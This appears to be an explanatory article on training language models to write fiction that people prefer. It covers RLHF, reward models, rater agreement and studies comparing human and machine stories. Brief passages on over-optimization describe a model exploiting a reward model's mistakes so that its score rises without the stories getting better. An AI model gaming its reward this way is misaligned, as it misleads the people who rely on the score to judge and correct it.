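# Aligning language models' creative writing with human preferences

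## What it means to align a model on story quality

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Aligning such a model means training it to produce what people want. Many requests have outputs that can be checked against a fact or a test, but short stories and poems don't, so developers rely on readers' opinions both to judge how well a model writes and to train it to write better.

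Writing a good story is a non-factual goal, meaning that no fact or test settles whether an output is right. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) uses the term "non-verifiable" for roughly the same idea, applying it to tasks judged by subjective criteria, such as aesthetics and creativity. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, call such tasks "fuzzy", and one of their two test cases is writing 1,000-word short stories. They study fiction partly with other hard-to-check uses in mind, such as alignment research, diplomacy and moral philosophy.

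### Why a program can check a proof and not a story

If someone asks a model for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, a few lines of code can extract the final number from its response and check that it is 77. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, pairs this example with a programming task, writing a function for the Fibonacci numbers, which a developer can test on inputs with known outputs. Checking proofs takes more elaborate software, but it can also be automated. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formal proof checkers Lean and Isabelle among the tools that can supply a training signal automatically. In the simplest version of such a signal, which Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) give as a formula in *Writing-Zero*, the model earns a reward of 1 when its answer matches the known one and −1 when it does not.

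As a contrasting case, Lambert gives two poems about an optimistic goldfish that two commercial models wrote in February 2025. One is in neat rhyming couplets and ends on love and grace. The other rhymes more loosely and plays on the goldfish's supposed three-second memory. A reader may well prefer one of them, but no program can check either poem against a correct answer, since none exists.

The AI researcher Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, lists five properties that make a task easy to train a model on: everyone agrees what a good solution is, checking a solution takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result of the check tracks quality closely, and the checker can rank many solutions to the same problem. Fiction does badly on most of these. A person needs several minutes to read a thousand words, while the largest training runs in Ye and Benton's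 experiments used on the order of 100,000 graded samples. A developer could pay enough readers to grade that many stories and average out some of the noise in their grades, but hiring more readers would not make them agree on what a good story is.

Still, this distinction applies to goals, and one text can serve goals of both kinds. A mathematician may want a proof to be valid, which is a factual matter, and also elegant, which is a matter of judgment. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts mathematics and software among its "creative domains" because people decide which work wins prizes and which code a project accepts. Similarly, a request for a poem can include a condition that a program can check, such as starting every sentence with the letter g.

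Spangher and colleagues split preference into parts. A program can check some of them, such as a story's length or paragraphing. People can put others into words, such as a preference for sentences that read aloud smoothly. The rest may include a tacit part, which readers share but cannot state, as well as noise and purely personal taste. Jia and colleagues place mathematics and code at one end of a spectrum and creative writing at the other, and quote a Chinese saying that the literary arts have no absolute first place.

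Developers have no test to run for story quality, so they ask people to judge it. People who could not write a good story can often still tell which of two stories is better, and Lambert offers this as a core intuition for why training on preferences works. Judges usually make pairwise comparisons, in which they read two texts and pick the better one. The win rate of one kind of text is the share of these comparisons in which judges pick it.

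Researchers use these judgements to measure a model, and developers use similar judgements to train it, so there is no independent standard for checking the result. A model trained to score well on predicted reader preferences can drift away from what readers actually like, and researchers can detect this only by asking more readers. In mathematics, they can detect that a model has learned to exploit a faulty grader by checking its answers against the correct ones.

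### The stages of training

OpenAI's InstructGPT model of 2022 set the standard training method, which is still the easiest to follow, though current models go through many more rounds. It begins with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of web text. The resulting model can continue a story but has no particular tendency to write one when asked.

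In the next step, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate good responses to a chosen set of requests, using about 10,000 request-response pairs in Lambert's account. They then collect people's choices between alternative responses and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people prefer. The reward model takes in a request and a response and outputs a single number.

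The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes responses to a further set of requests (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Each response gets a single score, so when a story has a good opening and a botched ending, the algorithm has no information about which paragraphs raised or lowered the score.

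RLHF balances two aims: a high average score, and closeness to the model from which the stage began. In symbols, training looks for the model π that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here x is a request from a collection D, y is the story the model writes in response, r(x, y) is the reward model's score, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. E is an average over requests and stories. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models' probabilities differ. It is the log probability of a story under the model in training minus its log probability under the starting model, averaged over many stories written by the model in training. It is zero when the two models are identical. The developers choose β, which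 sets how strongly divergence from the starting model is penalized.

Lambert derives the exact solution to this problem:

$$\pi_{\star}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where ∝ means "is proportional to", because the values on the right still need rescaling to add up to one. Numbers make the role of β easier to see. Take two stories that the starting model is equally likely to write, and let the reward model score one of them a single point higher. At β = 1 the ideal trained model writes the higher-scoring story about 2.7 times as often as the other. At β = 0.1 it does so about 22,000 times as often. A slight lead in score becomes near-certainty, which is one way that preference training can cost a model variety.

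A low β also leaves the model freer to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The score only approximates readers' opinions, and beyond some point a rising score no longer means better stories. Training past that point is called over-optimization. A later method, direct preference optimization, addresses the same problem but trains the language model directly on the pairs of texts, without a separate reward model.

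### From choices to scores

A reward model has to output scores, yet the people whose taste it should predict have usually only picked one text over another. The Bradley–Terry model connects the two. It assumes that each text has a hidden strength, and that the chance of a judge preferring text A to text B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

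If story A scores 1.2 and story B scores 0.2, the difference is 1.0, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that a judge prefers A. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same probability. A score therefore shows how good a story is only relative to another story.

Training adjusts the reward model to give the highest possible probability to the choices people made. For each pair, the loss (the quantity training tries to reduce) is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the text the judge chose. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, if the judge chose A. It rises to about 1.31 if the judge chose B, which the reward model had given a probability of only 0.27, and the correction is stronger. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) applies the same loss to pairs of short stories.

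The formula assumes that a single score can capture how much readers like a story. This means that if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. The formula also can't represent two groups of readers with opposite tastes. If half the readers love A and dislike B, and the other half feel the reverse, the two stories get equal scores, just as they would if everyone found them about equally good.

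Some information about judges' preferences is discarded before training starts. In early work at the AI company Anthropic, judges compared two responses on an eight-point scale, from one being far better to the other being far better, but the researchers trained only on which response each judge preferred. The preferred response also isn't necessarily good, since judges who see two dull stories still pick one.

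### How much judges agree

A reward model can only learn a shared taste if judges share one, so studies often report how often they agree. Raw percentages mislead, because two people who choose between two stories by tossing coins will agree half the time. Kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate to expect from chance. Take two judges who agree on 54% of pairs, each of whom picks the first and the second story equally often. Chance agreement is 0.5, so kappa is 0.04 divided by 0.5, or 0.08, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The equal split matters to the result. If both judges picked the first story 80% of the time, chance alone would produce 68% agreement (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and judges who agreed on 68% of pairs would have a kappa of zero.

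Judges can share a real tendency to prefer the same stories even when their kappa is as low as 0.08. Suppose each judge decides independently and picks the stronger story 64% of the time. Two judges would then agree on about 54% of pairs, which gives a kappa of about 0.08, yet the majority of a large panel would nearly always pick the stronger story. The same kappa would also arise if 64% of readers always preferred one kind of story and 36% always preferred another. Kappa alone therefore cannot distinguish unsteady judging from steady differences in taste, which call for different remedies.

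Some datasets also exclude disagreement by design. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) describes one of them, WritingPreferenceBench, for which professional evaluators scored paired texts from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional resonance. A pair stayed in only if at least two of three evaluators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point, so the dataset tests judges only on the clearer cases.

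### Four meanings of "preference"

In the simplest sense, story quality means how much readers enjoy a story. In *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity*, Sathya, Huang and Cheng (2026) gave each of 115 readers one story and asked how much they agreed, on a seven-point scale, with the statement "I personally enjoy reading this story." Each answer depends on the reader as much as on the story, and nobody else can correct it.

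Judged quality differs from enjoyment, since people can think a novel excellent without enjoying it, or enjoy a thriller they consider badly written. Kant held in 1790 that someone who calls a thing beautiful judges for everyone and demands that others agree (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment*). Yet he thought other people's verdicts could not confirm such a judgement at all, as the Encyclopedia.com article *Aesthetic Judgment* explains. Hume, by contrast, looked to the "joint verdict" of good judges as a standard of correctness.

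Researchers who pool expert ratings agree with Hume in practice, and they often tell the experts what to look for. For example, the criteria in *Beyond Correctness* (2025), which introduced WritingPreferenceBench, include effective narrative pacing and specific rather than generic content.

Judged creativity is narrower. Fein and colleagues use a common definition that requires a creative product to be both novel and valuable. A string of random words fails this test because it has no value, and a skilful pastiche may fail because it has little novelty. Sathya and colleagues measured creativity separately from enjoyment, using the statement "Overall, I consider this story to be creative." They presented a version of the statement again after readers had rated eleven specific features of the story.

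Finally, a model can be aligned with what people choose to read or pay for. Lambert distinguishes choice ("what do I want?") from preference ("is X better than Y?"). Spangher and colleagues collect "found" judgements, such as book deals, magazine selections and upvotes, instead of asking raters. The story pairs in LitBench also come from Reddit votes. Such records show what people do outside a study, but they also reflect price, timing, eye-catching titles and what else was available at the time.

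Studies of machine writing differ in which of these four they measure, and some measure several. In *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), for example, screenwriters choose the better of two stories and give reasons such as coherence and dramatic impact. In a separate evaluation, people rate stories from 1 to 12 for coherence, creativity and engagement. A text that wins on one measure may not win on another, so a win rate is hard to interpret without knowing what question the judges answered.

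The evidence on machine-written fiction and poetry comes from several kinds of study. In some, readers score one text at a time. In others, they compare a human's text with a machine's without knowing which is which, or read the same text with different claims about who wrote it. Votes and usage records are less direct evidence. Other studies test whether reward models and LLM judges (general-purpose language models that rate or compare texts without training for the task) make the same choices as people. Still others train models on such judgements, measure how similar the resulting stories are, or examine how readers' tastes differ.

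## Studies that score stories one at a time

Some researchers ask a judge to evaluate a single story, while others ask the judge to rank a small set of texts. These designs differ mostly in how much guidance the judge gets about what makes a story good, and in how much the judge's answer shows about where a story fails.

### What each design asks of the judge

Judges using a rating scale give each story a number, such as the seven-point answers that Sathya and colleagues collected. Rating scales are easy to fill in, but judges disagree about what a 5 means. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), 18 trained writers scored machine-written paragraphs from 1 to 10, and the median score was 7 for one writer and 2 for another. To make the scores comparable, the researchers measured how far each one was from that writer's average, relative to the writer's spread, and converted the results back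 to a scale from 1 to 10. This removes differences in severity but assumes that every writer received paragraphs of about the same quality, which is risky because some writers scored only 23 paragraphs. If a writer happened to get a weak batch, the adjustment would raise its scores.

The psychologist Teresa Amabile's consensual assessment technique is based on the premise that the most valid measure of a work's creativity is the collective judgement of experts in the field. Researchers ask experts how creative each piece is and pool their answers, without giving them criteria or a definition of creativity. The method works only if the experts agree to some extent, and researchers can't tell from a low score what was wrong with the story.

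A checklist splits the overall judgment into yes/no questions, so judges don't have to choose between a 5 and a 6, though they still have to decide how good an ending must be to get a yes. Ranking a small set of stories eliminates the effect of some judges scoring more harshly than others but, like a pairwise comparison, doesn't show how good the stories are overall.

Line edits require the most work from judges. The judge marks a phrase, rewrites it and names the fault, which shows researchers where the text went wrong and what a professional would have written instead. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, writers took around three hours per batch of 25 paragraphs, each about 200 words long.

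### The Torrance Test of Creative Writing

The best-known checklist for machine fiction comes from *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023), which combined yes/no questions with Amabile's reliance on experts. The checklist started from the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, in which people complete tasks such as thinking up unusual uses for an object. Those tests score fluency (how many meaningful ideas someone has), flexibility (how varied the ideas are), originality and elaboration (how detailed the ideas are).

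The researchers wanted to measure a finished story instead of a person's thinking. They asked eight experts, most of them teachers or graduate students of creative writing, how they would recognize each of the four qualities in a short story. The experts proposed 126 measures, which the researchers merged into 14 yes-or-no questions. A story's score is the number of questions answered yes. Some of the questions match the original tests only loosely. For example, fluency was originally a count of ideas, but here it is covered by five questions about matters such as pacing, coherence and endings.

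The researchers took 12 stories from *The New Yorker*, by writers including Haruki Murakami and the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux, and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each write a version from a one-sentence plot summary. The models tended to stop 20–50% short of the requested length, so the researchers had them expand their drafts repeatedly until they came within 200 words of the original, which may have added padding. The 48 stories, including the originals, averaged about 1,400 words.

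Ten new experts judged the stories: four university teachers of creative writing, two literary agents and four writers with MFAs. Three of them read each group of four stories, shuffled and without authors' names. They answered the 14 questions about one story, with a written reason for each answer, before going on to the next. They then ranked the four stories and guessed whether an experienced writer, an amateur or an AI had written each one.

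The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests, or about 12 of the 14. Claude's stories passed 30.0% and GPT-4's 27.9%, which is about four tests each, and GPT-3.5's passed 8.7%, or about one. The machine stories therefore passed roughly 3 to 10 times fewer tests. Three of the questions show how uneven the gap was:

| Percentage of "yes" answers | *New Yorker* | Claude 1.3 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Kappa |
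|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the world believable to the senses? | 94.4 | 58.3 | 41.7 | 16.7 | 0.33 |
| Does the ending feel earned? | 91.7 | 33.3 | 19.4 | 8.3 | 0.48 |
| Is there meaning below the surface? | 88.9 | 5.6 | 11.1 | 2.8 | 0.66 |

The question about the senses is whether sights, sounds, smells and textures make the setting feel real. A model can do this fairly well by adding description. An earned ending is harder to write, because the whole story has to lead to it. When experts failed a story on its ending, their reasons included that it moralized, stated the theme outright or turned unrealistically happy.

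The last question is about subtext. The researchers' example is Ernest Hemingway's "Hills Like White Elephants", in which a couple discuss an abortion without naming it. Each percentage in the table is based on 36 answers, so GPT-3.5's 2.8% represents one yes.

The experts agreed moderately on individual tests, with an average kappa of 0.41. Their totals, meaning the number of tests each expert thought a story had passed, agreed better, with a correlation of 0.69 between experts. Chakrabarty and colleagues take this as a reason to use all 14 tests together. But much of the correlation could come from the large gap between the *New Yorker* stories and the rest. Any two judges who give high marks to the *New Yorker* stories and low marks to the rest will produce similar totals, even if they disagree about which of two machine stories is better.

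Although the stories were anonymous, the experts attributed more than 80% of those by the two GPT models to an AI. Readers who suspect that an AI wrote a story may be less likely to answer yes.

A larger problem is that *The New Yorker* publishes some of the best short fiction in English. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists this among the study's limitations, noting that such polished stories may overstate the gap between people and machines and that the collection has no casual or mid-level human writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues considered adding amateur stories but decided against it, partly because of the cost, partly because "amateur" is hard to define, and partly because an estimated 33–46% of crowdsourcing workers were already using language models for their tasks. So their result shows that the models of 2023 wrote far worse than celebrated authors, but not how those models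 compared with most people who write stories.

Those models are more than three years old, and nobody seems to have repeated the whole experiment with expert readers and current models. Researchers have mostly reused its questions. In *NarrativeLoom* (2026), four professionals, including two screenwriters, used all 14 to judge a storytelling system. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) adapts them into scores for machine reviewers of fiction.

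*CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to repeating the 2023 study. It tested 17 models, up to GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, but used a language model as the judge and asked it only five of the 14 questions. Those five leave out the question about subtext, one of the two on which the 2023 experts agreed most. The answers were combined with results from other writing tasks into a score between 0 and 1, which ranged from 0.21 for the weakest model to 0.57 for DeepSeek-V3. Larger models generally did better, but these scores can't be compared with the 2023 pass rates.

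### Ordinary writers as the comparison

Results differ when the human stories come from ordinary people. In one experiment, 60 language models and 60 people wrote five-sentence stories around a few given words (one set in Hou and colleagues' version of the task is petrol, diesel and pump). By automatic measures, the machine stories were stylistically complex but less novel, surprising and varied than the average person's. Experts' ratings mostly matched these measures, but general readers rated the machine stories as more creative than the human ones.

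The proposed explanation is that the two groups respond to different kinds of complexity. General readers seem to value elaborate language, which the models produce easily, while experts care more about whether the ideas are unexpected. The format probably widens this difference. Five sentences have room for a premise and some striking phrases, but hardly for a character who changes or an ending that builds on an earlier detail. This leaves readers little to judge on pacing and endings, two of the things the Torrance questions examine.

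*I, ChatGPT* (Appel, Malecki and colleagues, 2025) used somewhat longer stories and a simpler comparison group. The researchers gave 100 German students 50 minutes each to write an entertaining story of up to 400 words on a set topic, such as a creative saleswoman. GPT-3.5 wrote stories on the same 100 topics. The researchers then recruited 380 readers online, gave each one story at random, and didn't mention AI until the end.

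Readers of the students' stories were slightly more absorbed than readers of the machine's. On a seven-point scale of narrative transportation, which covers attention, mental imagery and emotional involvement, the students' stories averaged 4.90 and the machine's 4.65. The gap is about a fifth of a standard deviation (d = 0.21), which means that a random reader of a student's story would report more absorption than a random reader of a machine's story about 56% of the time.

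The two groups did not differ in how novel, enjoyable or thought-provoking they found the stories. They differed only in absorption, and with four outcomes tested and a p-value of 0.042, that difference could easily be due to chance. A study at Villanova University found the opposite on absorption. Appel and colleagues also contrast their enjoyment results with those of Raffloer and Green (2025), whose readers enjoyed machine-written romance and science fiction more than stories by graduate students.

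Appel and colleagues offer pronoun use as an explanation for the gap. Personal pronouns made up 11.4% of the words in the students' stories and 8.9% in GPT-3.5's. The difference was greatest for "I", "me" and "my", at 2.8% against 0.2%, which suggests that the model almost never told a story in the first person. Readers' absorption was about 0.07 points higher on the scale for each extra percentage point of pronouns. Multiplying that by the difference of 2.55 percentage points gives 0.18, or roughly 70% of the gap of 0.25. The remaining gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

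This calculation, a mediation analysis, would be more convincing if the researchers had also rewritten some stories with more pronouns and tested the effect. The apparent effect of pronouns may come from something else that first-person stories have, such as access to a character's thoughts.

Length is another possibility. The students' stories averaged 406 words and the machine's 318, with very little overlap in length. Appel and colleagues found no significant effect of length, but their estimate is very imprecise. Nearly all the long stories came from people and nearly all the short ones from a machine, so the effects of length and authorship are very hard to separate.

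### Ranking four endings

Asano and Bastos (2026), in *How Creative is AI writing?*, reduced differences between texts by comparing different endings to the same story. They collected the first halves of 25 Japanese stories by professional and amateur writers, and four endings for each: the author's own, one by GPT-4 with no guidance, one by GPT-4 with detailed instructions, and one by the author and GPT-4 together. The 58 participants, most of whom wrote fiction or had studied literature, read all 25 stories and ranked the endings without knowing who or what had written them.

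An ending received 10 points for first place, 7 for second, 4 for third and 1 for last. Over 25 stories, the joint endings totaled 145.0 points on average, the authors' own 139.6, those from detailed instructions 134.6 and those without guidance 130.7. These differences are small. The highest and lowest totals are 14.3 points apart, or 0.57 points per story, which is about a fifth of the 3 points between one place and the next.

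In a further analysis, the joint endings scored reliably higher than the unguided machine endings (d = 0.56). They also scored slightly higher than the authors' own endings (d = 0.20), but this difference could be due to chance. Each kind of ending did better on some stories than on others, and this variation was about ten times as large as the variation between the four kinds.

The participants disagreed most about the authors' own endings, which received some of the highest totals as well as some of the lowest. They disagreed least about the joint endings. In focus groups with seven of the participants, people described the joint endings as polished and safe but short on originality. Asano and Bastos conclude that AI makes the quality of fiction less variable without clearly raising it. An average rank doesn't show this variation, which would matter to a publisher looking for a book that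 some readers will love.

The design favors GPT-4 in one respect, because a human writer had already supplied the premise, voice and characters in the first half. The joint endings had even more human help, since the original author worked on them and rewrote nearly all the dialogue.

Short passages also changed how people judged. Several focus-group participants said they paid more attention to wording and scene transitions, and less to the overall theme, than they normally would when reading. This probably applies to most of the studies in this section, so they provide little evidence about whether a model can sustain a plot.

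### What professionals change

*Can AI writing be salvaged?* uses line edits, which examine prose in the most detail. The researchers first took paragraphs from published writing, about three-quarters of them from *New Yorker* fiction, and had a model turn each one into a writing instruction. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B then responded to these instructions, with a prompt telling them to avoid clichés and ornamental language and to aim for nuance and subtext.

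Before the main study, eight trained writers edited 200 of the resulting paragraphs and described the faults in their own words. The researchers merged the writers' 50 labels into seven categories. In the main study, 18 writers made 8,035 edits to 1,057 paragraphs and assigned each edit to a category, using "other" only ten times.

Awkward word choice and phrasing accounted for 28% of the edits, poor sentence structure for 20%, unnecessary exposition for 18% and clichés for 17%. The rest concerned purple prose (language so ornate that it distracts from the story), a lack of specific detail, and inconsistent tenses. In one paragraph, a drunk man's words were "slurring together like a sloppy melody". The writer who edited it replaced this with "Z. was drinking more and more as the night went on." The three models had similar faults in similar proportions, and the writers' scores for them did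 not differ significantly. The word "unspoken" appeared in about 15% of the machine-written paragraphs.

Edits also depend on the editor. When three of the writers worked on the same 50 paragraphs, one made an average of 9.4 edits per paragraph and the others made 6.0 and 6.3. They often stopped at the same phrase but disagreed about what was wrong with it. For example, two of them objected to a description of numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle", but one called the phrase a cliché and replaced it, while the other called it redundant and cut it. The writers' agreement about where a paragraph goes wrong is therefore more reliable than the percentages for each type of fault.

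About 70% of the edits that weren't deletions also preserved the original meaning, according to an automatic similarity measure whose cut-off the researchers call fuzzy. A writer editing a 200-word paragraph can't do much about a dull idea, though they can fix details such as a weak simile.

### From edits to preference data

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) uses 1,282 pairs of paragraphs, each an original and its edited version, and assumes that the edited version is better. It trains reward models on 1,000 of the pairs and keeps the rest for tuning and testing. Each training pair yields up to four examples. In two of them, the model picks the better paragraph, once with the edited version first and once with it second, so that it can't learn to favour a position. In the other two, it predicts the score from 1 to 10 that the writer gave each version.

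Pairs of this kind have an advantage over two separate drafts because the two texts differ only where a professional saw a problem. Separate drafts may differ in many ways, and both may be bad. However, the same person edited the paragraph and scored the result, and people may overrate their own improvements.

Nine other professional writers provided a partial check by ranking three versions of a text: a machine's first draft, a machine edit picked at random, and the edit that the reward model scored highest out of 20. The top-scoring edits did best, with an average rank of 1.58, against 2.09 for the random edits and 2.26 for the first drafts. The writers' preferences matched the reward model's scores 66% of the time. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time when the scores were less than half a point apart, but 80% of the time when they were more than three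 points apart.

To test reward models more widely, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu assembled the Writing Quality Benchmark, a set of 4,729 pairwise judgements from five sources. It includes comparisons from the Torrance study, expert edits, and pairs of human paragraphs. The largest part, 1,959 judgements, comes from LM Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots' answers.

Their best reward model agreed with 74.3% of the judgements. GPT-4o, used as a judge without examples, agreed with 40.9%, which is worse than guessing. The 74.3% is an average over the five sources, and the model's scores ranged from 99.8% on a set that compares human paragraphs with machine-written ones to 51.0% on LM Arena. If every judgement counted equally, the figure would be about 70%. An AI detector, which does not assess quality, reached 65.0%, so a good part of the benchmark rewards recognising machine-written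 text.

The researchers also used a reward model to compare newer language models with trained writers. With prompts of about 30 words, the models' median scores were between 4.8 and 6.6, while passages by award-winning authors had a median of 8.9. With prompts of 150 to 200 words that spelled out the content, scores for GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose to around 7.0. MFA students who wrote from the same details scored 8.6.

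These numbers are weak evidence that models still lagged well behind trained writers in 2025, because the researchers had partly built the gap into the scale. Before this comparison, they retrained the reward model on 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, each assigned a score of 10, and 80 published paragraphs by MFA students, each assigned 7.5. The researchers chose those scores themselves; no reader had given them. The models' improvement with longer prompts is easier to trust, because it doesn't depend on comparing them with people. However, prompts that were half or three-quarters as long as the finished paragraph already contained many of its ideas.

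## Blind head-to-head comparisons of human and machine writing

Blind pairwise comparisons avoid some of the problems of scoring stories one at a time. Nobody has to decide what a score of 7 means, and researchers don't have to assign award-winning prose a score in advance. The result still depends on who wrote the human text and who judges the pairs.

"Blind" here means only that the texts are unlabeled. Most readers can't recognize machine prose, but some may. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews, cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants guessed whether short self-descriptions were machine-written and were right 50–52% of the time. It also cites evidence that people who use language models every day for writing can reliably spot machine-written non-fiction.

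*AI-Generated Poetry Is Indistinguishable from Human-Written Poetry and Is Rated More Favorably* (Porter and Machery, 2024) reported an early and much-quoted result. According to the summary in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, readers correctly told human from machine poems 46.6% of the time, slightly below chance, and rated the machine's poems higher for rhythm and beauty. The result left open whether people trained in writing would agree, and whether the same would hold for literary prose.

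### Fifty authors and two kinds of machine text

For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing programs and paid them $75 per excerpt to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Ernest Hemingway and Stephen King. Three writers imitated each author, which produced 150 excerpts of up to 450 words.

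The instructions included 20 sample passages by the author, a description of the author's style, and a detailed summary of a passage the author had written. The task was to write that passage again in the author's voice. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, and each wrote one excerpt per author. These excerpts are the "prompted" texts.

The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each of 30 living authors' complete works. They bought the books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one. They then trained each author's model to turn the descriptions back into the passages, leaving out the passage used in the test. Each model wrote one excerpt, which was compared with each of the three human imitations of that author.

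The 28 writers also judged excerpts, but never their own. The other judges were 516 general readers with college degrees from the United States and Britain. To compare quality, judges read two excerpts and chose the better-written one, considering coherence, fluency and effectiveness. To compare style, they also read the original passage and chose the excerpt closer to it. Three trained writers and about 20 general readers judged each pair on each question, for a total of 10,920 judgements.

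### What an odds ratio of 0.13 means

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their results as odds ratios, where a value above 1 means evaluators were more likely to prefer the machine's text to the human's, and below 1 means the reverse. On quality, the ratio for text from prompted models was 0.13 among trained writers and 1.82 among general readers. For text from fine-tuned models, it was 1.87 among trained writers and 5.42 among general readers.

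Trained writers chose the human text 73% of the time, which is less than three times as often as they chose the machine's. The figure of 0.13 is easy to misread as meaning that they chose it nearly eight times as often, especially because the paper describes a six- to eight-fold preference for human writing.

The difference comes from how the researchers arranged their data. Each judgement enters the regression as two rows, one for each excerpt, and each row records whether the reader chose that excerpt. Let p be the share of comparisons that the machine text wins. The odds of a machine excerpt winning are p/(1−p). Every machine loss is a human win, so the odds of a human excerpt winning are (1−p)/p. The reported ratio divides the first by the second:

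$$\mathrm{OR}=\frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2 \qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{OR}}}{1+\sqrt{\mathrm{OR}}}$$

The ratio is therefore the square of the odds most people would have in mind. When trained writers judged the quality of fine-tuned text, for example, they chose the machine's excerpt in 156 of 270 comparisons, or 58%. The odds were 156 to 114, or 1.37, and squaring that gives the reported 1.87.

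The regression coefficients are doubled in the same way. In this condition, the log odds of a human excerpt winning are −0.314, and the coefficient for machine authorship is 0.627, twice as large with the opposite sign. The standard error also doubles, so the significance tests are unaffected.

For prompted text, the formula holds only approximately because the researchers averaged over three models. Among trained writers, the log odds of a human excerpt winning are 0.978, or a 72.7% win rate. The mach ​ine coefficients are −2.406 for GPT-4o, −2.406 for Gemini and −1.246 for Claude, which average −2.02. Raising e to that power gives 0.13, and converting the square root of that number also gives a human win rate of about 73%.

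An earlier version of the paper, based on fewer general readers, seems to contain the same misreading. It reports an odds ratio of 1.55 for prompted text and says these readers chose the machine's excerpt in 61% of the quality comparisons. Dividing 1.55 by 2.55 gives 61%, but the square-root conversion gives 55%.

With the current figures converted in this way, the results are less extreme than the ratios suggest:

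| Text and judges | Quality: odds ratio | Quality: machine wins | Style: odds ratio | Style: machine wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, trained writers | 0.13 | 27% | 0.16 | 29% |
| Prompted, general readers | 1.82 | 57% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Fine-tuned, trained writers | 1.87 | 58% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Fine-tuned, general readers | 5.42 | 70% | 16.65 | 80% |

The average for prompted text combines results that varied widely by model. Trained writers chose GPT-4o's and Gemini's excerpts for quality 19% of the time each, but chose Claude's 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 33% to 54%). That interval includes 50%, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that they preferred human writing to Claude's. General readers chose GPT-4o's excerpts 62% of the time, Claude's 60% and Gemini's 50%.

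### How much the judges agreed

When judging the quality of prompted text, trained writers agreed with each other more than general readers did, with kappas (agreement beyond chance) of 0.41 and 0.08. If the researchers calculated kappa from the labels "human" and "machine", two trained writers agreed on about 77% of pairs (60% expected by chance) and two general readers on about 55% (51% expected by chance). General readers therefore preferred machine text only slightly and often disagreed with each other, which makes any one reader's choice a noisy signal for training.

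After fine-tuning, the trained writers agreed even more, with a kappa of 0.67 for quality. They chose the machine's text only 58% of the time overall, but they mostly agreed on which pairs it had won and which it had lost.

The agreement between readers makes the 58% less certain than the paper suggests. Chakrabarty and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 52% to 64%. Their method allows for the same reader judging many pairs but treats different readers' judgements of the same pair as independent. With three judges per pair and a kappa of 0.67, the 270 judgements carry about as much information as 115 independent ones (270 divided by 1 + 2 × 0.67). A rough interval on that basis runs from 49% to 67%, which includes an even split. Accounting for each machine excerpt appearing in three pairs would widen it further.

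The other results for fine-tuned text are better supported. The trained writers' 74% for style remains far above half after the same adjustment. General readers made seven times as many judgements and preferred the machine's writing by a larger margin than trained writers did. The evidence therefore strongly supports the claims that fine-tuned models imitated these authors more closely than the writers did and that general readers preferred the results, but only weakly supports the claim that trained writers found the machine's prose better.

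### One experiment in two papers

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that expert judges preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases when the models were prompted, and machine writing in 62.2% of cases after fine-tuning. These figures come from the same experiment as the first paper's, so they don't independently confirm its results. Both papers describe 28 writers, the same 50 authors, the same models and the same numbers of pairs, and the experts' kappas match. The 2026 paper also has 131 general readers, as the earlier version of the first paper did, and refers to the first paper for an analysis of "a larger dataset".

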